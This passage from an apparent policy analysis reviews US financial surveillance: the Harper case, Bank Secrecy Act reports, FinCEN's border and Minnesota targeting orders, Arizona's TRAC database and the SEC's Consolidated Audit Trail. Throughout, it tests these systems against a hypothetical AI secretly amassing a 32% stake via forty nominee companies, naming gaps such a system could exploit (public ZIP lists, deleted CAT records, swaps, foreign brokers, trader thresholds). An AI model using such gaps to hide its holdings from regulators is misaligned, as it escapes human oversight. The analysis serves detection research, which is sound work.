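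*Harper v. O'Donnell* came fairly close to raising the question. In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sought records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase with a "John Doe" summons, which describes a group of people without naming them. After a court fight, the summons covered more than 14,000 accounts, belonging to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year. James Harper, one of the customers, argued that the IRS had searched his records unlawfully. He pointed out that anyone who can link a person's name to a cryptocurrency address can trace that person's other transactions on the public ledger. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled against him in 2024, holding that *Miller* controlled the case and *Carpenter* did not help him. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2025, which set no precedent but left the appeals court's ruling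 in force.

In *Harper*, the IRS chose a group by a rule, without starting from a suspect, and asked a company to identify the members. A search for hidden AI would have to do the same to find unknown nominees. The main check was a statutory requirement that a judge find a reasonable basis for believing that people in the group might have broken tax law.

### What a search for hidden AI could do

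Suppose Congress ordered every bank to report all transfers above $1,000 to FinCEN, so that software could look for companies that share a hidden source of money. The government would argue that *Shultz* lets it demand reports from banks about transactions they take part in, and that under *Miller* the customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the contents. The Right to Financial Privacy Act would not apply, because a federal law would require the reports. Once FinCEN had the data, no existing rule would require a warrant for each search.

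Customers would have three serious replies. They could ask the Court to enforce the limits Powell set out in *Shultz* and *Miller*, or to extend *Carpenter* to payment records on this scale. They could also invoke the First Amendment, which may be a stronger argument. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, because the state was collecting far more than it needed. A database of transfers would contain many of the same names. But the government would say that it was collecting records of every kind of payment and had not singled out donors, and it is unclear which argument would win.

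The doctrine also protects only the collection of information. If an agency froze an account because software had flagged it, the owner could invoke the constitutional rules on seizures and due process, which *Miller* did not address. In practice that protection might come late, because a bank can close an account on its own initiative after filing a suspicious activity report. The customer would then be in dispute with a private company that may not explain its decision.

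The wording of the Bank Secrecy Act would be an obstacle to creating such a program without Congress. The Act authorises reports that are highly useful for listed purposes, such as criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and FinCEN would have to explain how searching for AI systems behind lawful share purchases served one of them. Congress could remove that obstacle with an ordinary statute.

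### How useful the reports are

Investigators say the reports are essential. In February 2026, the head of the IRS's criminal investigation unit called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" (IRS, 2026). According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), the unit checked the database in 94% of its cases, and 88.6% of the investigations it opened had at least one filing linked to the main subject. The FBI's figures, published by FinCEN, are lower, with reports linked to 47.6% of active investigations in its organised-crime drug program and 15.1% in its international terrorism program.

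These figures show that investigators use the reports a great deal, but not how often the reports uncover a crime nobody knew about. Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases originated from a filing. Of those, 89.3% started with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report, so currency transaction reports started about 1% of all the unit's new cases.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) bases the critics' case on this difference. Anthony works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to repeal the Act. Anthony argues that if the reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone, investigators could get the same information from the bank with a warrant. The government would then not need to collect it from everyone in advance, which costs the industry an estimated $59 billion a year.

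The headline comparison unfairly sets reports used by hundreds of agencies against new cases at just one of them, and its figure of 275 cases is too low. Anthony estimates that the unit opened 2,631 investigations, and 11.7% of that is about 308. The 275 matches only the cases that began with a suspicious activity report. But the correction barely weakens the argument, and the GAO has stronger evidence. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

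A warrant would not fully replace the reports. Investigators need to know which bank to approach before they apply for one, and a suspicious activity report can identify it. Criminals also move money before investigators can get a warrant. The IRS also warns against doubling the cash threshold, because in at least two thirds of the investigations that began solely with a cash report, the main subject had a report for combined transactions below $20,000. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some low-value reports, though it rests on very few investigations.

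Bank reports have been more useful for supporting a case, when investigators already had a name to look up, than for starting one. This matters for covert AI accumulation because nobody would yet suspect a hidden system that acts through forty respectable nominees.

### The political complaint

In a March 2024 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government raised a different objection, that federal agencies had used banks to spy on conservatives after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to the report's main findings, which Kellerman quotes in *Trump and the Future of Financial Surveillance*, federal law enforcement suggested that banks filter payments on Zelle, a money-transfer service, for words such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP". FinCEN circulated material on using merchant codes to find possible extremists, including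 examples of purchases at ordinary sporting-goods shops. The committee also reported that Bank of America had given the FBI, without any legal process, a list of customers who used its cards in the Washington area around January 6.

Kellerman adds that the search terms also included "KAMALA", "PELOSI" and "SCHUMER", which the committee did not emphasise. That fits a search for threats against politicians of both parties better than a search for one party's supporters. The quoted passages do not show how many banks ran the searches or what happened to the customers they identified, but in them officials propose lawful political speech and lawful purchases as reasons to look at someone, with no judge involved.

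Kellerman did not expect a new administration to give up this power, and thought the greater risk was that it would redefine who counts as suspicious, for example by targeting undocumented immigrants who send money home. Events in 2026 partly support that prediction, although the administration reduced some kinds of collection.

### Opposite movements in 2026

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September the department was considering raising the thresholds for suspicious activity reports and cash reports. The thresholds might depend on how long a bank had known the customer. That would spare many ordinary people from being reported, but it would also help an AI system whose companies had banked for three years without drawing attention.

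In October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals on cryptocurrency. One would have required record-keeping, verification and reporting for certain transactions with "unhosted" wallets, which people control without a financial institution. The other targeted mixers, services that pool users' coins to hide where they came from.

In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 proposal to lower the record-keeping threshold for transfers into or out of the country from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). FinCEN had also wanted to lower the threshold for passing customers' details between institutions. The proposal drew nearly 3,000 comments, and some commenters warned that it would interfere with the money migrants send home and push people towards less supervised channels. Both thresholds remain at $3,000.

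The movement in the other direction began on May 19, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). News reports had led banks to expect a duty to collect proof of citizenship, but Semafor's *Trump executive order to stop short of requiring banks to collect citizenship* reported that the White House had retreated after the industry objected. The order itself contains no such duty. It directs its instructions at government agencies:

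- The Treasury had 60 days to warn financial institutions about risks from people without permission to work and from their employers, with a list of warning signs.
- It had 90 days to propose stronger rules on checking customers. The rules should ensure that banks can ask about immigration status and work permission when other risk factors justify it.
- The Treasury and the banking regulators had 180 days to consider changes to identity checks, taking account of the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates.
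- Banking regulators had 60 days to issue guidance on the credit risk of lending to people without permission to work.

Some of the warning signs are familiar from money-laundering cases, including shell companies and nominee accounts that hide the real owner. The forty companies would match that description. Another warning sign is opening an account with an individual taxpayer identification number and without verified lawful immigration status. The IRS gives these numbers to people who have to pay tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Citizenship EO Muddies Noncitizen Lending* (2026) found that the guidance issued by June focused on these numbers as a possible risk factor.

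FinCEN's proposed rule, which followed on November 17, would loosen some bank checks and tighten others. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks would no longer have to collect details of a company's owners again each time it opened another account, making permanent an exemption FinCEN had already granted. But the proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and work permission, and it would stop them accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying a company's owner. These bank checks continue even though the federal government has ended most ownership reporting to its own register. Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026) also draws this contrast.

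Supporters of the order can say that it addresses real financial crimes that the Bank Secrecy Act already covers, such as payroll tax evasion and forced labour. But it also brings immigration status into a system that Congress built to find criminal money. It does this mostly through permissions and warnings, and a bank worried about its regulator may treat permission to ask about immigration status as an expectation that it will. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why they asked and whether any answers went to immigration enforcement. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

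## Cash and remittance reporting on the US southern border

In March 2025 FinCEN issued a geographic targeting order, which temporarily imposes extra reporting on firms in a named area. It required cheque-cashing shops, currency exchanges and money-transfer agents in parts of California and Texas to report nearly every cash transaction above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. The order expired after six months, but FinCEN has issued three successors, and the latest covers a county that borders Colorado.

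### A power meant for named businesses

Congress created this power in 1988, in what is now section 5326 of title 31 of the US Code, because money launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. FinCEN's director, acting for the Treasury Secretary, must first find "reasonable grounds" for concluding that extra records or reports are necessary to carry out the Bank Secrecy Act or to stop people evading it. The director can demand reports from any business or group of businesses in an area, on any kind of payment, above a threshold the director chooses. Orders could originally last up to 60 days. The USA PATRIOT Act raised the limit to 180 days, and FinCEN can renew an order repeatedly.

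The Treasury at first planned to use the orders fairly narrowly. According to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, officials explained in 1989 that they would choose an area, from a few city blocks to a large metropolitan area, identify the businesses in it and send each one the order by registered or certified mail. The orders would be confidential, because criminals who heard of one would take their money to a branch it did not cover.

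A 1991 order fitted this plan closely. It applied to one money-transfer firm in Houston, where an informant had uncovered wrongdoing and the IRS had carried out a search. Later orders covered whole trades. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025) describes orders for New York firms sending money to Colombia and the Dominican Republic (1996), businesses in the Los Angeles Fashion District (2014) and electronics exporters near Miami (2015). But investigators in New York and Los Angeles had already found laundering in those trades, and agents in Los Angeles had seized about $90 million in cash the month before the order.

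### From 30 ZIP codes to whole counties

The border order of March 11, 2025 covered every money services business (a non-bank firm that cashes cheques, changes currency, or sells transfers or money orders) in 30 ZIP codes, home to more than a million people in total. For each cash transaction between $200 and $10,000, the business had to send FinCEN a currency transaction report identifying the customer. A wilful violation could bring a civil fine of up to $71,545 per transaction, or prison.

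FinCEN said it chose the ZIP codes for their closeness to the border, border crossings and number of ordinary $10,000 reports per resident. In Texas, it listed 2,414 reports for 16,425 residents in one El Paso ZIP code, or about 147 per thousand, but 25 reports for 56,712 residents in the Eagle Pass ZIP code, or fewer than one per thousand. The Eagle Pass ZIP code apparently qualified because of its border crossings.

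FinCEN replaced each order as it ran out:

| Period | Threshold | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | $200 | 30 ZIP codes in seven counties of California and Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 | The same area, more of Texas and two Arizona counties |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 | 12 counties in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, and some California ZIP codes |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 | ZIP codes in eight counties of New Mexico and Texas |

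The higher threshold was a real concession, which FinCEN (2025) said was meant to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. The owner of a Texas chain of exchange shops had testified that its average transaction was $200. At that average, at most one in five transactions could reach $1,000, so the chain would no longer have to report most of its transactions.

But the area covered by the order grew, first adding Santa Cruz and Yuma counties in Arizona (Greenberg Traurig, *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs To Comply*, 2025) and later expanding to 12 counties (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN issues new geographic targeting order for southwest border*, 2026). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), drops California and Arizona but lists about 300 ZIP codes, in counties with roughly 3.5 million residents.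 It is still called an order for the "southwest border", although it covers Albuquerque, which is more than 200 miles from Mexico, and San Juan County, New Mexico, which borders Colorado.

### Paperwork and lost customers

Novedades y Servicios, the San Diego shop in the Ninth Circuit case, typically has one person on duty. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a currency transaction report. Under the first order, at least 99% of its transactions would have required one. The shop estimated that, at 25 minutes each, the reports on its cheque-cashing alone would take about 15 to 17 hours a day. In Texas, one business expected its monthly reports to rise from five to 6,000, and another from 31 to 7,276.

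The plaintiffs made these forecasts, but their estimate of the time per report was close to FinCEN's own estimate of about 24 minutes for a non-bank firm without automated filing. Other evidence came from the weeks when the order was in force. A petrol station in El Paso that cashes pay cheques had filed about 500 reports by the May hearing, and its cheque-cashing revenue had fallen by 30%. Valuta, an El Paso exchange business, stopped accepting transactions of $200 or more while it worked through a backlog of about 700 reports.

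Novedades was under the order for one week before a judge stopped it. In that week, 50% to 60% of the customers who heard the owner explain the rule left without completing a transaction. Some feared being put on a list of criminals. One told her that a shop outside the covered area had phoned him to win his business.

Orrick's *Money services business challenges FinCEN's southwest border reporting order* (2026) describes an Arizona firm's lawsuit against the March 2026 order. Even at the higher threshold of $1,000, the firm expected to file about 4,000 reports a month, which would take 1,595 hours.

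The order also burdened customers unevenly. Many people who use Novedades have low incomes and no bank account. Someone with an account could change the same few hundred dollars at a bank next door without triggering a report, because the order did not apply to banks. The report also includes details from an identity document, such as a passport or green card, which immigrants may be particularly reluctant to give the government. The harm the plaintiffs showed was lost business and customers' fear of the reports. Neither the San Antonio nor the Ninth Circuit ruling describes an official misusing a border report.

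### The government's case about cartel money

In February 2025 the government designated six large Mexico-based drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and FinCEN presented the border order as a way to find their money. According to an internal FinCEN memorandum, traffickers may bring cash and cheques to the border from across the United States, then use money services businesses to exchange them or move their value to Mexico. They can also hire people to split the money into small transactions at several shops. FinCEN set the reporting threshold at $200 to catch nearly all of these transactions while excluding the smallest payments. When it reissued the order in September 2026, FinCEN quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying it would give law enforcement "the actionable data they need to follow the money".

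This is a plausible account of how laundering could work. Judge Fred Biery, who heard the San Antonio case, scoffed at the idea that a cartel would launder millions in $200 increments. But $200 was the minimum, and the order would also have applied to couriers carrying $3,000 each.

The evidence about the size of the problem was much weaker. FinCEN's memorandum did not estimate what share of these transactions was criminal, and according to the Arizona complaint, FinCEN conceded internally that most of the businesses' work was "legitimate and essential". FinCEN cited two criminal cases, but both were far from the border, in Sacramento and Atlanta, and involved corrupt owners, who could also ignore a reporting rule. According to one of FinCEN's own sources, moving $1 million would take about 2,564 remittances of the average size, $390, and cartels were using Chinese money launderers and cryptocurrency.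 At the May 2025 hearing, the government conceded that it did not know whether FinCEN could act on the new reports or whether they had produced anything useful. The order was then only four weeks old, so not knowing whether the reports had been useful is less damaging than not knowing whether FinCEN could act on them.

Publishing the order also created the problem officials had predicted in 1989, since anyone could look up which ZIP codes to avoid. Caruso, Wake and Peikoff (2026) assert in *A court finally tells FinCEN there is nothing questionable about buying* that cartels did move and that FinCEN followed them into new counties. They give no evidence, and they work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against FinCEN. But the incentive to move is obvious, and an AI system hiding its money could read the list as easily as a cartel could.

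### What the courts decided

On May 12, 2025, Judge Biery blocked enforcement of the order against ten Texas businesses and one owner. A week later, he wrote that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court had upheld reports on "abnormally large" cash transactions, but the order's $200 threshold covered most of these businesses' transactions. When the government relied on the third-party doctrine, Biery cited *Carpenter*'s warning against stretching old precedents to new situations and refused to extend *Shultz* to everyday payments.

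This reasoning is weakest for the customers, because *Carpenter* left the third-party doctrine in place for bank records. The businesses have a stronger claim because they were objecting to a demand for their own records, a question *Miller* did not decide. An older Supreme Court case also allows judges to reject overly broad demands for business records.

In October 2025 a federal judge in El Paso adopted Biery's reasoning and protected the businesses suing there, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The government had meanwhile appealed the San Antonio ruling to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The court heard the case on November 3, 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that the judges seemed inclined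 to keep the order blocked. One judge suggested that the choice of ZIP codes was "random". The court was still considering the case on September 3, 2026, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Justice, which represents the businesses.

The Ninth Circuit ruled first. On July 13, 2026 it voted two to one to uphold an injunction protecting all the covered businesses in San Diego and Imperial counties. It found the order probably unlawful for three reasons, all drawn from section 5326 and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions:

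- Section 5326 lets FinCEN act only by "order", which in administrative law means a decision about particular parties on particular facts. The border order set a general policy for unnamed businesses, so it was really a rule.
- An agency that makes a rule must normally publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. FinCEN had not done so.
- FinCEN had not considered what compliance would cost. Its only evidence that it had was an unapproved draft memorandum dated "March XX", and government lawyers could not explain the missing date.

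The court did not need to decide whether the order also violated the Fourth Amendment, so it declined to. *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (Papers, Please!, 2026) objects that the California rulings therefore did not address the rights of the customers whose details FinCEN wanted.

Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought Novedades had not shown the irreparable harm that an early injunction requires. He did not defend the order's legality, and he accepted that the plaintiffs might well win in the end. Novedades had given no figures for its revenue, its profit or the cost of another employee, and it had barely explored filing software, which a Texas business said could cost up to $3,700 a month. Lee also fairly pointed out that the 50% to 60% loss applied only to customers who had received an explanation, who may have been a minority. The majority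 replied that the government had conceded that the harm was beyond speculation.

Seven weeks later, FinCEN issued a new order that left out California and Arizona, both in the Ninth Circuit. The order still covered Texas and New Mexico, where no appeals court had ruled, and continued to exempt businesses protected by injunctions.

### The same tool in Minnesota

FinCEN has also used a targeting order against welfare fraud in Minnesota. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred* explains that fraudsters took state and federal money meant for people who needed food, housing or disability support, and sent some of it abroad. The order dates from February 2026, and FinCEN has since renewed it. It requires banks and money transmitters in Hennepin and Ramsey counties, around Minneapolis and St Paul, to report transfers of $3,000 or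 more to recipients or banks outside the United States. FinCEN has exempted some banks from reporting certain categories of sender.

The threshold is high enough to leave out most family remittances, and the area is more clearly connected to the suspected crime than some of the border counties are. But this order goes further by covering electronic transfers as well as cash. Banks in these two counties must send FinCEN information they would normally keep until investigators asked for it. That is much closer to what a search for covert AI accumulation would need, and FinCEN introduced this requirement without a new law.

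### Arizona's database of money transfers

Mass collection of remittance records in the region began long before 2025. The Transaction Record Analysis Center (TRAC), a non-profit organisation in Arizona, holds records of money transfers for police to search. It grew out of a dispute between Arizona's attorney general and Western Union. In 2007, a state appeals court rejected a blanket demand for the company's records, but Western Union agreed to supply records in a 2010 settlement. A revised settlement in 2014 led to TRAC's creation.

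In March 2022 Senator Ron Wyden revealed that Homeland Security Investigations, part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had been adding to the database. It had used customs summonses, which no judge has to approve, to obtain about six million records of transfers above $500 involving four border states and Mexico. It stopped in January 2022, after Wyden's office asked about the summonses. Wyden called on the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to investigate.

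The database stayed open despite this. In January 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Arizona's attorney general had sent at least 140 subpoenas of its own to money-transfer companies between 2014 and 2021. The database had grown to about 150 million records, and officers from more than 600 agencies could search it without a warrant.

TRAC had a lower threshold than the current border order, covered a much larger area, and had no expiry date. Yet it operated for about eight years before Wyden's disclosure, while the border order was challenged in court within three weeks. FinCEN had published the border order, and the businesses had to explain it to their customers. People whose transfers went into TRAC had no comparable warning.

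### Cash purchases of homes

FinCEN's reporting requirements for home purchases also began as temporary orders. From 2016 it required title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami without a mortgage, and it kept renewing and widening the requirement. In 2024 it finalised a permanent national rule on unfinanced transfers of homes to companies and trusts. The rule took effect on December 1, 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on March 19, 2026.

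FinCEN had asked for public comments this time, but the court found that the rule exceeded the statute. FinCEN had relied on its power to require reports of "suspicious" transactions. As Caruso and colleagues explain, the court held that FinCEN had not shown that buying a home without a loan was suspicious as a category, and left the constitutional questions undecided. Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule* reports that the judge applied the decision nationwide and doubted that FinCEN could repair the rule. FinCEN then suspended the reporting.

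The same reasoning would make it hard to label every transfer between small companies suspicious just because a few might conceal an AI system. But it would not directly limit FinCEN's powers over cash reports or targeting orders, since neither requires a transaction to be suspicious.

### Limits that Congress could remove

Most of these limits came from statutes and administrative procedure. FinCEN could meet the Ninth Circuit's objections by proposing a formal rule, inviting comments and giving a serious account of the costs. Bradley's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026) advises businesses to prepare for a revised order or such a rule. Public comment may have helped persuade FinCEN to withdraw its $250 proposal on international transfers, but an agency can go ahead despite objections if it answers them reasonably.

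Congress could exempt targeting orders from public comment. The Ninth Circuit cited an environmental law that contains such an exemption. Congress could also give FinCEN explicit authority over cash home purchases. Customers and businesses would then depend mainly on the Fourth Amendment. The San Antonio ruling is the fullest statement of that argument in these cases, but it is preliminary, protects a handful of businesses and is under appeal.

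McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) predicts that the decision will help other kinds of business challenge broad targeting orders. The decision leaves FinCEN free to issue narrow ones. If investigators already suspected a few of the forty nominee companies, FinCEN could order their banks to report the companies' transfers, which would intrude on far fewer people than a search of every account. But an order to one named bank could also expose the finances of an opposition party that keeps its money there. Section 5326 makes such orders confidential by default, so the party might never learn that there was an order to challenge.

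## The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades of any size in listed shares and options across the whole US market, whereas FinCEN's border orders applied to certain shops in certain counties. Of all existing systems, the CAT comes closest to being able to reveal the forty companies' combined 32% stake. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, has been letting the exchanges remove customers' personal details from the CAT since 2020, and in November 2026 it proposed taking over the whole system.

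### Why regulators wanted a single record

For decades, investigators found out who had traded a share by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, but people still call the requests "blue sheets". Regulators also had separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asks the public how to reform the system, describes combining these sources as slow, complicated and prone to error.

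The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 made the problem obvious. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, but government staff took almost five months to publish an explanation. The SEC proposed the CAT 20 days after the crash and adopted it in 2012 as Rule 613. The SEC gave a broader reason for the rule, which was that trading had become fast, electronic and scattered across many venues. The CAT would have explained only part of the crash, because the official account traced the start of the fall to a large sale of stock-index futures, which the CAT does not cover.

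Rule 613 required the "self-regulatory organisations", rather than the SEC, to build the database. These are the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the rule.

### From order to execution

Suppose a dentist tells her broker to buy 500 shares at $20 or less. The broker reports the order to the CAT and sends it to an exchange, which reports receiving it. She then lowers her limit to $19.90, buys 300 shares at that price and cancels the rest. The CAT receives a report of each step. FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, links the order numbers in these reports and gives the sequence a single identifier.

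Blue sheets would show only the purchase of 300 shares. The CAT's additional detail helps regulators find "spoofing", in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them. A spoofer might offer many shares on one exchange to push the price down, buy at the lower price on another and then cancel the offer. Blue sheets would record only the purchase, while the CAT would also record the cancelled offer.

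The system is too slow to stop a trade in progress. Firms must report by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade. After firms correct their errors, a fully linked version is ready by the sixth day.

Authorised staff at the SEC, FINRA and every exchange can query the CAT without a warrant or suspicion of a particular person. They may use the data only for regulation, so an exchange may not use a rival's data to win business. The plan requires the operator to restrict users' access according to their jobs, verify their identities and log what they do. There were 27 self-regulatory organisations in April 2026 and 29 by November, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

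### One code for each customer

Each broker gives the dentist's account its own identifier. If she has accounts at two brokers, the two identifiers have nothing in common, and her trading looks like that of two people. The CAT customer ID solves this in two steps:

1. Each broker converts her Social Security number into a scrambled value and sends only that value to a separate, isolated part of the CAT.
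2. That part of the system scrambles the value again, which produces her customer ID.

Both brokers apply the same method to the same number, so they get the same code. A regulator can then find every account attached to that code and see all her trades together, while the CAT never receives her Social Security number.

Anyone who obtained everything needed to reproduce both steps could reverse the scrambling. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and an attacker could scramble them all to make a table matching each number to its code. At a million numbers a second, that would take about 17 minutes. Keeping the second step in an isolated system makes such an attack harder, but the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, has raised concerns about the information the system retains to generate the codes.

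The code is also less reliable for foreigners. A foreign investor might show one broker a passport and another a national identity card, and the CAT could then assign two codes to one person. The SEC acknowledges that this may hide the full extent of someone's trading.

### What regulators have used it for

Regulators' basic argument for the CAT is that they cannot supervise a market if they see only parts of it. A March 2026 SEC order describes the goal of Rule 613 as timely access to comprehensive trading data.

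SEC staff used CAT data in their 2021 report on GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price soared that January. They found that the number of accounts trading the stock rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on January 27. They also concluded that enthusiasm for the stock, more than forced buying by investors who had bet against it, kept the price high for weeks. With blue sheets, they would have had to collect the trades broker by broker and would not have seen orders that failed or were cancelled.

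An enforcement case from December 2022 is more relevant to hidden AI systems. The SEC accused a trader at a large asset manager of telling an outside partner about the firm's upcoming orders so that the partner could trade first. It put their profits at about $47 million and credited CAT data with helping to uncover the scheme. The two men did not share an account or a name, but the timing of the trades connected them, because the partner repeatedly traded just before the asset manager. A search for nominees would likewise need to find customers who look unrelated but trade as if under common control.

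But the asset manager's huge orders gave investigators an obvious pattern to compare other trades against. They would have no such pattern if forty small companies quietly bought one stock over three years.

### What it could show about the forty companies

The CAT records trades and does not record holdings, so an analyst would have to estimate each company's stake:

*shares held now* = *shares held at the start of the data* + *shares bought* − *shares sold*.

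This works well if the data go back to the company's first purchase. But the SEC now allows the exchanges to delete CAT data older than three years, to save money. The AI system in the invented case took three years to build its position. If it then stopped trading for another three, the exchanges could delete the records of every purchase while it still held 32% of the shares.

If analysts looked in time, they could use software to search for groups of customer IDs that had bought the same stock, held it and traded little else. Like a search of bank records, this would also flag innocent groups, such as clients of one financial adviser or readers of one newsletter. To tell the innocent groups from the others, investigators would want to know where the money came from, but the CAT contains no bank records.

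Shared addresses, or one person authorised to trade for several companies, would have been useful clues. The CAT collected companies' addresses and recorded who was authorised to trade for them until the SEC's January 2026 order allowed the exchanges to remove this information.

The SEC's large-trader rule would not help much either. Anyone who trades at least $20 million or two million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month, must register with the SEC. The rule combines all accounts under one person's control, so splitting a position among them should not avoid registration. But it relies on traders to identify themselves, and a broker looking for unregistered ones has to consider only the trades it handles. Buying $80 million of shares evenly over three years comes to about $2.2 million a month, so even someone who openly controlled all forty companies would normally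 fall below the thresholds. The SEC has asked whether it should raise them fivefold.

The AI system could also gain much of its influence outside the markets the CAT covers. Brokers report corporate and municipal bond trades to other systems. Shares in private companies do not trade on the stock market, so an AI system could buy a whole private chip-design firm without creating a CAT record. Buying shares through a foreign broker on a foreign exchange would not create one either.

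Swaps create a more serious gap because they can conceal positions even in shares that the CAT covers. In a total return swap, a bank agrees to pay a client whatever the client would have earned by owning a share, and the bank usually buys the share to protect itself. The CAT would then show the bank's purchase but not identify the client. Archegos, a private investment firm run by Bill Hwang, used such swaps with several banks to build enormous positions in a few companies. No single bank knew the total. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. A swap does not normally give the client votes at shareholder meetings, so an AI system would eventually need the shares themselves if it wanted control of a company, but not if it wanted only money.

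### The case against watching every investor

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce is the CAT's best-known critic within the agency. When the SEC published the concept release in April 2026, she argued in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* that no budget cut or deleted data field would change the fact that the government requires a record of every investor's orders and trades. She objects to the premise that the government may monitor people it does not suspect of anything.

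Peirce gives several reasons why people with nothing to hide should care. The government that collects the data also decides what counts as wrongdoing. Fighting even a baseless accusation takes time and money. And people who get used to this kind of monitoring may accept it in other parts of their lives. She trusts the SEC's current staff, but thinks limits on power have to account for the few officials who might use the CAT to pursue a personal or political enemy.

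Peirce's point about a few bad officials is her strongest, because it holds even if most regulators are honest. She gives no example of anyone misusing the CAT in this way, but the SEC takes the possibility seriously enough to ask in the concept release how it could stop staff from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

A false accusation would be fairly easy to construct from a long trading history. Suppose three in every hundred of an innocent person's trades happen to come just before a large, favourable price move. Someone who makes *n* trades has a chance of

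1 − (0.97)*ⁿ*

of making at least one that looks like insider trading. For 100 trades, the chance is about 95%. An investigator who starts with a suspicious price move has to explain why one particular trader deserves attention. An official who starts with an opponent can go through the trades until one looks bad.

A list of share purchases usually reveals less about someone's private life than a bank statement, though it can show how rich they are, when they needed cash and which companies they own shares in. The CAT is therefore probably less intrusive than a file of all payments would be, even though it covers its own market more completely than FinCEN's reports cover banking.

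Two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, challenged the CAT in a Texas federal court in April 2024. In the case, now called *Davidson v. Atkins*, they argue that Congress never authorised such a system and that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment. The SEC replied that the third-party doctrine applies because investors had already given the information to their brokers. It also says its statutory powers over market records allow it to require the CAT.

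In October 2024 the court refused to block the CAT while the case continued. The investors filed an amended complaint in January 2025, but the case has since spent long periods on hold. In February 2026 the court granted the SEC's request to extend the pause until July 15. The SEC has changed much of what the investors were suing over, which makes a ruling on the original system less likely. If the CAT becomes an SEC database without names, a court would have to decide whether collecting a person's lifetime of trades under a code is a search of that person.

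### Taking out the names

The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 would have stored customers' personal details alongside the trading system. The SEC has since removed these requirements in stages:

| Date | What the CAT no longer has to collect |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' Social Security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individual US customers |
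| January 2026 | The same details for foreigners, and names and addresses for companies and authorised traders; companies' tax numbers |
| March 2026 | The numbers that identify registered large traders |

The first two steps were exemptions, which a later SEC could have withdrawn fairly easily. The order of January 13, 2026 wrote them into the plan and also allowed the exchanges to delete the names and addresses they had already collected. The exchanges were still making these changes in April.

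Regulators can still find out who is behind a code. They use the customer ID to find the person's accounts, then ask each broker for the name and other details. Brokers normally have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. If investigators wait for the final data on the sixth day before sending one, they might not have a name until 16 business days after the trade, or just over three weeks. For the forty companies, they would need to contact every broker involved, and they would get only the nominees' names.

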